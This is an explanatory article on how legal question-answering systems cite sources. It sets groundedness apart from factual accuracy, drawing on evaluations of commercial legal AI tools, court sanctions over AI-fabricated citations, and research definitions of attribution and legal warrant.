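# Groundedness in legal question answering: what it requires and how it differs from factual accuracy

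## How legal question-answering systems work and what a legal citation asserts

Legal question answering is the use of software to answer questions about the law in ordinary prose. A lawyer or a member of the public types in a question, such as whether an employer must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard, and the system returns a few paragraphs with references to statutes and court decisions. Groundedness is the degree to which legal sources support the claims in such an answer, and to which a reader can trace each claim back to those sources. It differs from factual accuracy, which is whether the answer is true, regardless of what it cites. People easily confuse two senses of groundedness. Textual groundedness is support from the documents supplied to the system, while legal groundedness is support from the law that governs the question in the relevant jurisdiction at the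 relevant time.

### From question to cited answer

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. Most commercial legal tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first finds documents in a library and then has a language model write an answer from them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led test of the leading American products, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare this change to letting a student take an exam with the book open. A model asked for the year of an obscure judgment may give a plausible but wrong year if it has no documents to work from. With RAG, the system looks up the case and the model copies the date from the record.

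The process has five steps, and errors can enter at each one, starting with the user's question. Users leave out the state they are in or the relevant date, and some questions rest on a mistake. Magesh and colleagues gave Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. The answer did not correct the error and added more false information about the case.

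The system then searches for documents. Some systems match keywords. Others convert the question and every document into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings, and fetch the documents nearest to the question. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether a source applies. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real order from a federal trial court in Virginia. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the search matched the name of the plaintiff, William Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the roughly 900-word order.

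Judgments can run to dozens of pages, so software then filters the results and extracts the passages that look most useful, and the model receives only those. Out of context, a sentence that sets out the losing side's argument can read like the court's view. A passage can also be accurate but out of date. Lexis+ AI answered a question on abortion law with the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. The answer cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that LexisNexis's own database marked with a favourable symbol. But the answer relied on that case's description of *Casey*.

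In the fourth step, generation, the model receives the question and the passages together and writes the answer, but it is not confined to the passages. Magesh and colleagues point to a hazard particular to law. Where a special rule displaces a general one, the training data may contain far more text about the general rule, and the model may reproduce that instead of the retrieved passage. Models also invent text. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research quoted a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure under which deadlines are "jurisdictional", meaning that a court loses its power over a matter once the deadline passes. In *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004), the Supreme Court had held the opposite about deadlines under a related provision.

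Last, the system attaches citations. The model may write them as it generates the answer, or a separate program may match the finished sentences to documents. Either way, engineers can ensure that a link opens a real document far more easily than they can ensure that the document supports the sentence beside it. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues reply that if real links were enough, a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would count as hallucination-free, even when the case had nothing to do with the answer.

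These examples come from products of spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool within weeks of the test. Newer systems often search several times, with the model reading one batch of results before writing the next query, which gives it some chance to correct a bad search. The steps are still the same, and an answer can still diverge from its sources at the same points.

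### Sources of law and their weight

An authority is a legal source that a lawyer can cite to support a point. The two main kinds are statutes, which legislatures enact, and case law, the rules that courts lay down as they decide disputes. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a court's decision is a precedent that later courts may have to follow.

Whether a court must follow an earlier decision depends on where each court sits in the system. The United States has a federal court system and a separate system in each state. In the federal system, district courts hold trials, thirteen courts of appeals hear appeals from them, and the Supreme Court is above them all. Twelve of the courts of appeals each cover a region called a circuit. The Fifth Circuit covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and its published decisions are binding authority in the federal trial courts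 of those states. In California they are only persuasive authority, which a judge may follow if the reasoning seems good but is free to ignore. Some decisions carry little weight anywhere. *Luther v. Locke* was an unpublished opinion that had been cited only once outside its own litigation, so even a correct account of it would have been an odd answer to a request for notable opinions.

Jurisdiction, the territory and the class of disputes over which a court or legislature has power, can determine which answer is right. Courts of appeals sometimes read the same federal statute differently, which lawyers call a circuit split. One of Magesh and colleagues' test questions asks whether, "in the Sixth Circuit", the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to accommodate an employee whose disability makes commuting difficult. A ruling from another circuit may use nearly identical language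 without settling the law in the Sixth Circuit. Of the 202 test questions, 70 depended on similar differences of place or time.

Sentences within a single judgment also differ in legal authority. The holding is the rule or result on which the decision rests. Remarks the court makes in passing are dicta and are not binding. Judges also recite the parties' arguments, summarise the ruling under appeal and discuss other cases, sometimes at greater length than the holding. An exact quotation from any of these other passages can therefore misstate what the court decided.

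Legal authorities can also lose their force. On appeal, a higher court may reverse a judgment or vacate (annul) it. In a later case, a court may overrule a precedent, abandoning its rule for the future, as the Supreme Court did with *Casey*. Legislatures amend and repeal statutes. Lawyers check how later courts have treated a decision with a citator, such as Shepard's on LexisNexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, which flags decisions that have been overruled or criticised. The citator did not help with *Reynolds* because the overruled rule was in a case that was still good law.

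A legal citation can be very exact. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gives the example of a statement that due process requires notice "reasonably calculated to apprise interested parties", followed by *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.*, 339 U.S. 306, 314 (1950). The case begins on page 306 of volume 339 of the *United States Reports*. The number 314 is the pinpoint citation, which identifies the page said to support the statement.

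### What a citation asserts

A lawyer who writes that sentence about due process and cites *Mullane* after it is making a claim about due process and also claiming that *Mullane* supports it at page 314. According to Verma, a citation both names an authority and represents that the authority supports the point. But not all citations are offered as direct support. A lawyer may cite a case only to record what happened earlier in the same litigation, or use a signal such as "cf." or "but see" to mark a comparison or a contrary view. In the court opinions and briefs that Verma studied, about seven in ten citations were substantive, meaning that they were offered as direct support for a statement of law.

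American lawyers are personally responsible for that second claim. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a paper in a federal trial court, or later argues from it, certifies that its legal contentions "are warranted by existing law" or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. They certify this to the best of their knowledge and belief after a reasonable inquiry. This does not guarantee that the contentions are correct, and courts do not punish lawyers under this part of the rule merely for getting the law wrong.

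Lawyers also have duties under professional ethics rules. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the states adopt in their own versions. Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, including the preparation that a matter reasonably needs. Model Rule 3.3, as described in the ABA magazine Family Advocate, prohibits lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court, or failing to correct a material false statement they made earlier. The ABA's first ethics opinion on generative AI applied these duties to lawyers' use of the technology. According to LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), the ABA recognised problems including inaccurate analysis of authorities and citations to nonexistent opinions.

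The subject became famous through *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a case in which ChatGPT invented court opinions for a lawyer. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer needed authority that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the time limit, and he asked ChatGPT to argue the point. The first answer contained no case law. When he asked for specific holdings and more cases, Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote, "the chatbot complied by making them up." One invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, a panel of three real judges and a page reference that belongs to another case. ChatGPT had no legal database to search, so this was the kind of closed-book failure that RAG is meant to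 prevent.

Castel wrote that a fake opinion "is not 'existing law'" and that citing one cannot amount to a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after both Avianca and the court had failed to find them. He imposed a $5,000 penalty and, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, required the lawyers to write to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion.

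In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers reported that even the few cited cases they could find did not support the points for which Mata's side cited them. The invented *Varghese* opinion also cited real decisions as authority on the bankruptcy stay, although several of them never discuss it. Lawyers misused real cases before chatbots existed. Castel mentions a lawyer from 1993 who failed to disclose that the only decision he cited for an argument had been vacated on appeal, and another who used ellipses to change what a court had held. Both received only an admonition.

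In February 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 over a reply brief that she had drafted largely with AI and had not checked. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod's opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other misrepresentations of law or fact. The brief attributed four of the fabricated quotations to a single Supreme Court decision, *Fox v. Vice*. It also cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as a decision reversing sanctions for lack of evidence of vexatious intent, when the court in *Lewis* had affirmed the sanctions. None of the 21 errors involved an invented case, so a database search for the citations would have found every case. The claims were misgrounded, meaning that the cited source did not support them.

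The lawyer told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges checked the case summaries on the free databases she named and found none of the false quotations. They indicated that a more candid answer would probably have led to a lighter penalty. Elrod observes that AI errors in court filings are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases.

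Removing the quotation marks from a fabricated quotation does not make the account of the case accurate. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, opposing counsel pointed out fictitious citations and fabricated quotations in a brief. The lawyer who had signed it filed a corrected version the next day. According to Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), the correction deleted quotation marks but kept the false accounts of the cases. The new brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for a principle about the financial interests of fiduciaries that appears nowhere in that decision. Counsel insisted that the authorities were real and supported the argument. Will treated the signature as a certification to the court, and the duty to check as one that a lawyer cannot delegate to a paralegal, let alone a program. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) that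 the lawyer who signed eventually had to pay $2,500 himself.

His clients had still won the underlying dispute. The side whose lawyer the Fifth Circuit fined had also won on the main point. Six weeks before the fine, the same court had set aside the sanctions that her brief attacked, partly because the sanctioned lawyer needed a better opportunity to defend himself. One of her 16 fabricated quotations states that due process requires notice and an opportunity to be heard before a court imposes sanctions. That is correct as a general statement of American law, but the decision she cited for it does not contain the words. Checking whether the sentence was true would not have exposed the fabrication, which raises the question of how an answer must relate to its sources, in addition to being true.

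## Three meanings of "grounded"

Researchers who test legal AI disagree about what makes an answer grounded, so an answer can meet one definition and fail another. An example from *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, shows the differences. A person has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The court entered judgment on May 1, 2026, and the person asks whether they have 30 days to file a notice of appeal, the document that starts an appeal. A tool says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure.

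The rule is real and on topic. The Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026) gives the limit in a civil case as 30 days after the entry of judgment, but the same sentence cites three provisions that make exceptions. The first, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), gives every party 60 days if one of the parties is the United States, a federal agency, or a federal officer or employee sued over official duties. The VA is a federal agency, so the person has 60 days. Thirty days from May 1 is a Sunday, so the 30-day deadline would be Monday, June 1. The 60-day deadline is June 30. Someone who read the tool's answer on June 10 might give up an appeal that they still had almost three weeks to file.

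### Support from the supplied text

The most exact definition of textual groundedness comes from outside law. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) calls the property attribution and names its test Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). In this test, the system supplies a set of passages *P* from a larger collection. A statement *s*, read as of time *t*, is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

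The test requires *s* to be a standalone proposition, meaning a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know the time. "He was 25 years old" does not qualify, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, the same words mean that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the hearer judges that fuller sentence. A Wikipedia paragraph with Harrison's birth date and the album's release date supports the fuller sentence without stating his age at the release. AIS therefore allows short inferences as well as restatements.

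The tool's "yes" must also be read in context, where it means that a person who lost a federal civil case against the VA has 30 days after judgment to appeal. A checker has to put that whole sentence, including the VA, after "According to *P*". Testing only the words "30 days under Rule 4(a)(1)(A)" would check a weaker claim than the one the person will act on.

Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond the text. An answer fails if any part of it lacks support or if it misleads by leaving out important context. But the annotators did not judge whether the source was true. The framework leaves the quality of the source to other measures, so an answer that faithfully repeats a wrong deadline from a handout passes.

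The "generic hearer" is harder to identify in law. The study's nine annotators were trained in the task but had no special expertise, and they could set aside any source that required expert knowledge. Annotators like these would set aside a great many court judgments. A lawyer and a layperson may also interpret the same passage differently. A lawyer who reads "in a civil case", for example, will wonder about cases against the government.

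Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, wrote a definition of the same kind for law. They work at Thomson Reuters Labs, part of the company that owns Westlaw. For them, a grounded response is "firmly rooted in, supported by, and directly attributable to" the legal material provided to the model. They name four parts:

- Factual alignment: the content matches the source documents and addresses the legal question.
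- Source attribution: a reader can trace the information back to specific texts.
- Fidelity of legal interpretation: the supplied materials bear out the conclusions, and the answer keeps procedures, context and legal terms intact.
- No unsupported extrapolation: the answer stays within the material and adds no claims of its own.

One of their examples concerns the duty to preserve documents for a lawsuit, under the case law of the federal trial court in Manhattan. In the grounded response, the duty lasts until the lawsuit is over or the party no longer has reason to expect one. In an otherwise identical copy, it lasts until the lawsuit is over or the party asks the court to dismiss it. A reviewer who has the retrieved documents can catch the change without already knowing any New York law.

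Much of the case for textual groundedness is that it lets an evaluator judge the model separately from the search, with all the necessary evidence at hand. Some legal tasks also require little more. Magesh and colleagues accept that for contract analysis or document summaries, fidelity to the input matters more than general facts about the world. A lawyer who asks what notice period a lease contains wants the period in the lease, even if a statute makes the clause unenforceable.

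The definition also suits large general tests. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) has 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) and an instruction to answer from it alone. In one legal example, the document describes how different federal appeals courts treat a budget provision that limits marijuana prosecutions, and the user asks what the First Circuit concluded. A model passes if it reports the document's account correctly, whether or not that account is still good law. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which describes the later version of the test, the prompt writers had instructions to avoid questions that need expert knowledge. A high score on the test is evidence that a model can stick to a document, but only weak evidence that it can handle a legal source whose meaning depends on other sources.

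Trautmann and colleagues write that grounding is vital for compliance with laws and precedents, but none of their four parts covers whether the supplied documents are the law that governs the question. If the search returns the wrong rule, an answer can satisfy all four parts and still give the VA litigant the wrong date.

### Support from the governing law

In their test of commercial research tools, Magesh and colleagues call a response grounded if its key factual propositions "make valid references to relevant legal documents". They note that this differs from usage in computer science, where groundedness means adherence to the supplied documents, even if they are irrelevant or inaccurate. Magesh and colleagues require an answer to be "correctly grounded in actual governing caselaw". If a tool retrieves a case from the wrong jurisdiction and describes it perfectly, they count the answer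 as misgrounded, though they acknowledge that a computer scientist might call it grounded.

Their reason is that they were testing the search and the model together, as a customer uses them. A lawyer who subscribes to a research tool cannot replace its search when it fails. Sellers also make promises about the whole product. A Thomson Reuters official, quoted by Magesh and colleagues, said that the company's checks "ensure our answers are grounded in good law". A test confined to the text supplied to the model could not confirm or refute that claim.

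The two appeal deadlines show how easily a search can bring back the wrong law. They are next to each other in the same federal rule, in similar language, and which one applies depends on the identity of one party.

By this definition, the 30-day answer to the VA litigant fails no matter which passage the tool retrieved, because Rule 4(a)(1)(A) does not set the deadline in a case against a federal agency. (In their own scoring, Magesh and colleagues would have stopped a step earlier, since they grade groundedness only for answers that they have already found correct.)

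Checking an answer against the real authority is not enough to reach that verdict. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of how often models invent things over several turns of conversation, uses an evaluator to check legal citations in two ways. "Reference grounding" requires that the authority exist online and match the citation details exactly. "Content grounding" requires that the authority fully support the description of it. This is stricter than checking against the excerpt the tool retrieved, because a misstatement that matches a garbled excerpt would still fail. But the statement that Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets an ordinary 30-day limit for civil appeals would pass both checks even if that limit did not apply to the person who asked.

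Legal groundedness does cover it, but the definition depends on the words "valid", "relevant" and "inapplicable", and an expert has to decide what they mean for each answer. Two lawyers who disagree about a citation may be disagreeing about the date, the court, the facts or the standing of the source, and readers can't tell which from a single label.

### Legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz try to spell out what that expert is judging. They define legal warrant as a relation *W(c, a, k)* among a claim *c*, an authority *a* and a legal context *k*. Where no authority is available, *a* records its absence. The context records the jurisdiction, the forum (the court or agency involved), the date of the analysis, the procedural posture (the stage the case has reached), the type of user, the collection of sources, and the scheme by which that legal system ranks its sources. A claim has warrant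 from an authority only if five conditions hold:

- The authority exists.
- It supports the claim.
- It applies in the recorded context.
- It is current on the date of the analysis.
- It has the legal status that the answer gives it, for example as binding rather than persuasive.

The relation covers only consequential claims. A claim is consequential if whether it is true would plausibly affect what the user does, such as when they file, which remedy they seek or whether they look for professional help. In a tool for lawyers, a claim is consequential if it would need supporting authority in a memorandum or brief. "You have 30 days" is consequential, but a remark that deadlines vary and that the user should check local rules usually is not.

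In the VA case, *c* is the claim that the person has 30 days, *a* is Rule 4(a)(1)(A), and *k* includes a federal civil judgment of May 2026 with a federal agency as a party. The authority exists and is current, but it does not apply, so it does not support the claim. If the opponent were a private company, the same sentence with the same citation would meet all five conditions. Legal groundedness would give the same two results, but the warrant record also shows which condition failed and which fact made the difference.

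A source's currency and status can matter even when the deadline is right. Court clerks in Brooklyn have sent litigants a form letter, the Eastern District of New York's *Notice to Litigant* (2011), that gives the deadline as 30 days, or 60 if the United States or one of its officers or agencies is a party. Suppose a tool gives the VA litigant the 60-day limit and cites this letter. A grader of legal groundedness might well accept it as a relevant legal document. To find warrant, a grader must also check whether the 2011 letter still reflects the rule in 2026, which the grader cannot tell from the letter alone. It does. The Fourth Circuit's text of March 2026 has the same two periods, and the amendment that the Supreme Court of the United States (2026) ordered for December 1 changes only Form 4, which concerns a litigant's ability to pay fees. The grader must then check how the answer describes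 the letter. If it presents a clerk's summary as the controlling authority, the answer fails on status, although the deadline is correct.

A system could avoid every unwarranted claim by refusing to help. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore score "response policy" separately: whether the system should have answered, narrowed its claim, asked for a missing fact, warned the user, corrected a false premise or abstained. One of their sample replies to the VA litigant is that the appellate rules govern deadlines and that the person should consult a lawyer. Both points are sound, but the reply omits the 60-day deadline.

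They tried out the labels in a small pilot with six questions: the VA appeal, the same appeal against a private company, a question that wrongly assumes Justice Ginsburg dissented in the same-sex marriage case, whether *Casey* still controls abortion law, a bankruptcy deadline, and a housing claim from a tenant who gives no location. For each question they wrote three answers by hand. One states a default rule, one refuses broadly, and one claims only as much as the available authority supports. From these 18 answers they drew 42 pairs, each matching a claim with an authority.

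All 18 answers pass on the existence and topical relevance of their sources. Five of the six default answers fail on warrant. The exception is the 30-day answer in the private-company case, which is correct. The six refusals pass on warrant for the little they assert, but they fail on response policy. Only the six careful answers and that 30-day answer pass on response policy.

Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the questions to provoke particular errors, wrote the faulty answers themselves, and tested no deployed system, so these figures do not measure how often real tools fail. They present the pilot as a test of whether the labels can separate one kind of failure from another, but even there it supports less than their argument needs. In their published labels for the 18 answers, all five answers that fail on warrant also fall short on ordinary sentence-level support, with three rated partial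 and two failing outright. The pilot therefore separates warrant from checks that a source is real and on topic, but not from a strict check of support. Two of the default answers also pass on existence only because they name no source.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a follow-up with 20 to 50 questions, answers from several public systems and two annotators per item. They concede that their case would weaken if warrant scores rarely changed the outcome of an evaluation.

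A verdict on warrant also depends on how much someone has written into *k*. The pilot's approved answer to the VA litigant gives the 60-day period and tells the person to confirm who the parties are and compute the date under Rule 26. It leaves out Rule 4(a)(4), under which certain timely motions, such as one for a new trial, make the time to appeal run from the order that disposes of the motion. If the person had filed such a motion, "60 days from judgment" would also be wrong. The approved answer in the private-company case does mention these motions. A longer list of context fields would catch this omission, but no list is guaranteed to include every fact that a deadline depends on.

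### How the retrieved passage changes the verdict

Whether the 30-day answer is textually grounded depends on what the search found. The table shows several combinations of passage and answer for the VA question.

| Passage supplied to the model | Answer given | Textual groundedness | Legal groundedness | Legal warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summary with the 30-day limit and no exceptions | 30 days, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A) | Passes | Fails | Fails: rule does not apply |
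| Full text of Rule 4(a)(1)(A) alone | 30 days, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A) | Partial; fails if read strictly | Fails | Fails: rule does not apply |
| Rules 4(a)(1)(A) and 4(a)(1)(B) | 30 days, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A) | Fails | Fails | Fails: rule does not apply |
| Rules 4(a)(1)(A) and 4(a)(1)(B) | 60 days, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(B) | Passes | Passes | Passes, if no motion reset the clock |
| Rule 4(a)(1)(A) alone | 60 days, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(B) from memory | Fails | Passes | Passes, if no motion reset the clock |
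| The clerk's letter of 2011 | 60 days, citing the letter as binding | Passes on the deadline | Arguable | Fails: wrong status |

The full text of Rule 4(a)(1)(A) is the hardest case for a textual check. It contains both the 30-day deadline and a warning that exceptions exist. An answer that omits the warning lacks important context, so a strict annotator would reject it under AIS, which has no middle grade. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test built on Canadian case law, rates support by the supplied context from 0 to 2, and a 1, for partial support, would be a natural score here. With only this passage, the best a model can do is state the 30-day rule, mention the exceptions and tell the person that Rule 4(a)(1)(B) may change the deadline.

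Even drawing the correct answer from the correct passage takes some outside knowledge. Rule 4(a)(1)(B) refers to "a United States agency" and does not mention the VA, so a reader must already know that the VA is an agency. Rashkin and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with a passage that lists the running times of three films. A hearer can use it to confirm the total length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if they already know that those three films make up the trilogy. Few people would question that the VA is an agency, but whether a less familiar public body counts as one may be the point in dispute.

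The combinations also help locate a fault. If an answer has textual but not legal groundedness, as with the bare summary, the fault is in the search rather than the model. If the model had both rules and still answered 30 days, the search worked but the model failed. The fault is harder to see in the 60-day answer from memory, which is true and correctly cited. A lawyer grading the product would have no complaint, but the model went outside the text it had, and doing so would produce a confident error wherever its training data are out of date.

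For someone building or training the model that writes the answers, textual groundedness is therefore the right test, with the passages held fixed. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) paired each of 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, with several sets of ten passages. In half of the sets, they left out the passage that supports the answer, along with its neighbours on the same topic. The preferred response to those sets is to abstain, even if the model knows the law, and only a standard tied to the supplied text can reward that. They score legal correctness separately because a response can follow its context faithfully and still reach the wrong legal conclusion.

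A law firm choosing between research products is buying the search along with the model, so it has no reason to hold the passages fixed. Legal groundedness tests both, which means graders have to know or find the governing law for every question.

Warrant, together with response policy, is suited to judging advice, especially advice to people without a lawyer. A lawyer who reads "30 days under Rule 4(a)(1)(A)" can open the rule and see the exception, but a person who has just lost a case without a lawyer may simply count the days without checking for it. The extra detail takes a lot of expert time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 hours for a first set of 250 questions in one or two narrow fields, and they warn that hard items may take longer.

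## Where groundedness and factual accuracy part

Changing the source cited for a legal statement can change whether the statement is grounded, but not whether it is true. Magesh and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Does the Constitution protect a right to same sex marriage?" An answer of "yes" that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision establishing that right, is true and grounded. If the answer instead cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 decision behind the warnings that American police read to suspects, it is still true but misgrounded. If it cites nothing, they call it ungrounded.

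False statements can also be grounded or ungrounded. Under *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, states could regulate abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb, as long as they did not place an "undue burden" on the woman's choice. Since *Dobbs* in 2022, federal courts have applied rational-basis review, which upholds a law that is rationally connected to a legitimate state interest. The Lexis+ AI answer that gave undue burden as the current test had support in *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case in which the court describes that test. Ask Practical Law AI made the same false claim but linked to three of its publisher's articles that all discuss the reversal of *Casey*, including one with "After the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

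| | The cited text supports the statement | No cited text supports the statement |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The Constitution protects same-sex marriage, citing *Obergefell* | The same statement, citing *Miranda* or nothing |
| **False** | The undue burden test still governs abortion laws, citing the account of *Casey* in *Reynolds* | The same statement, citing three articles that discuss the reversal of *Casey* |

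In this table, "support" means textual support. If it meant legal groundedness, the cell for false but supported statements would be almost empty, because a valid and applicable authority that supports a statement of law normally makes it true. Magesh and colleagues accordingly count a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, though they accept that such a case may still help a lawyer start a search. A grader applying their stricter standard catches the error in the *Reynolds* answer only because the grader already knows about *Dobbs*. Someone who only compared the answer with *Reynolds* would pass it.

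The result can also depend on which text the checker uses. When Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules, the rule it named did not support the claim. Magesh and colleagues think the claim came from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision among the documents the tool had retrieved. The claim might therefore have passed a check against everything the tool retrieved, even though it would fail a check against the rule.

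A statement can change from false to true while its relation to its source stays the same. The legal research tool Ask Practical Law AI answered that the law can prohibit a person under a domestic-violence restraining order from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit. The article it cited reported that the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban in *United States v. Rahimi* (2023), and Magesh and colleagues scored the answer as a hallucination. In June 2024, within months of their test, the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit and upheld the ban. The ruling made the answer correct, but an unrevised copy of the article would still have contradicted it.

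### The Stanford coding scheme

Magesh and colleagues graded correctness before groundedness. They called a response correct if it was factually accurate and relevant, even if it dealt with only part of the question, and incorrect if it contained any factual inaccuracy. If the tool declined to answer or gave something irrelevant, they recorded a refusal. When a question rested on a false premise, though, they counted a refusal as correct if it mentioned finding no pertinent sources.

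They graded groundedness only for the correct responses, and combined the two grades into three overall labels.

| Correctness | Groundedness | Overall label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grounded: key propositions have valid references to relevant legal documents | Accurate |
| Correct | Misgrounded: key propositions have citations, but the answer misreads the source or the source does not apply | Hallucinated |
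| Correct | Ungrounded: key propositions have no citations | Incomplete |
| Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
| Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

A true answer that cites *Miranda* for same-sex marriage therefore gets the same label as a false one. Magesh and colleagues reason that the tool has made a false assertion in both cases, because wrongly claiming that a source supports a statement is itself a false assertion. An answer without citations makes no claim about a source, and they call it incomplete because it lacks the authorities the user needs.

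Vendors have used "hallucination" more narrowly. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". The *Miranda* answer would not count under either definition. A company could therefore report fewer hallucinations than the Stanford team for the same answers.

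The team also did not grade the groundedness of incorrect answers, so the study cannot show how often false answers were faithful to a source. Both undue burden answers would be classed as hallucinated, though their faults differ. Lexis+ AI did not account for later law that had displaced the rule in its source. Ask Practical Law AI had sources that discussed the change but misrepresented them.

Magesh and colleagues identified likely causes of the hallucinations, including poor retrieval and faulty reasoning. But one hallucination can have several causes, and the hallucinations include true answers with bad citations, so these figures do not measure how often groundedness and accuracy differ. The overall hallucination rates, between 17% and 33% for the three commercial tools, also combine false answers with true but misgrounded ones. The study grades each response as a whole, so one wrong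 date makes a long response incorrect, and the groundedness of its other statements is not graded.

The omission matters little under the team's definition, but a developer would need those grades to decide whether to fix the search or the model.

### Faithfulness and factuality in general AI research

Researchers who study language models outside law usually call groundedness "faithfulness" and factual accuracy "factuality". *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) defines faithfulness as alignment with a particular source and factuality as consistency with knowledge of the world. The paper tests only faithfulness, which a checker can assess without knowing whether the source is right.

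*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) puts the difference formally. Let *R* be the reference answers that a dataset provides for a question, and let *c* be one claim in a model's answer. The notation *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference entails the claim, so that the claim must be true if the reference is. There are three possibilities:

- *R* ⊨ *c*: the reference supports the claim.
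- *R* ⊨ ¬*c*: the reference contradicts the claim, which researchers call an intrinsic hallucination.
- Neither holds: the claim adds something on which the reference is silent, which they call extrinsic.

Whether *c* is true is a separate question from whether it is grounded. Suppose the reference answer on same-sex marriage consists of "yes" and a citation to *Obergefell*, and a model adds that the justices voted five to four. This is true, but the reference neither supports nor contradicts it. A test of faithfulness would therefore flag it as a hallucination, though a test of factual correctness would not.

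An answer can be faithful to its reference and still be wrong if the reference is out of date. A dataset compiled in 2021 would give undue burden as the test for abortion laws. A model that repeated this in 2026 would be faithful to the reference but wrong about the law, while one that correctly described *Dobbs* would fail the test of faithfulness. Reference answers can go out of date in any field, but in law a single judgment can make many of them wrong at once.

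Examples from general research do not always separate the two properties. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the agency rejected it. The summary is both unfaithful and false, because the article was right. An evaluator could find the error by checking either the article or the facts. The two checks give different results only when the source is wrong, outdated or silent.

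According to the same taxonomy, researchers lack standard terms and measures, which makes hallucination rates hard to compare. Later work supports this. In *HalluScore* (2026), human annotators label every answer for both factuality and faithfulness, but faithfulness means adherence to the role and question in the user's prompt. An answer that misinterprets the question is unfaithful, while a correct "60 days" to the VA litigant could be labeled both factual and faithful without a source. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also counts text as unfaithful if it conflicts with the user's instructions or with what the model wrote earlier. A high faithfulness score may therefore be unrelated to whether legal documents support the answer.

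Rashkin and colleagues' "According to *P*" test does not assess truth, but they suggest that an evaluator could assess factuality by combining it with a measure of the source's quality. They assume that a working system may choose its sources for their trustworthiness. That is reasonable for an encyclopedia, but a legal source can be reliable on one point and obsolete on another. *Reynolds* would probably score well on any general measure of quality, even though its account of *Casey* is obsolete. A useful measure of legal source quality would have to depend on the question and the date.

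For the same reason, making a model more faithful does not always make it more accurate. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), which presents a method for keeping models closer to the supplied text, notes that this text may conflict with what a model learned in training. If the search finds the special 60-day rule for appeals involving a federal agency, but the model would otherwise apply the more common 30-day rule, following the supplied text gives the right deadline. But if the search finds *Reynolds* and the model learned about *Dobbs* in training, following the text gives the wrong test.

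### Why the law cares where a rule comes from

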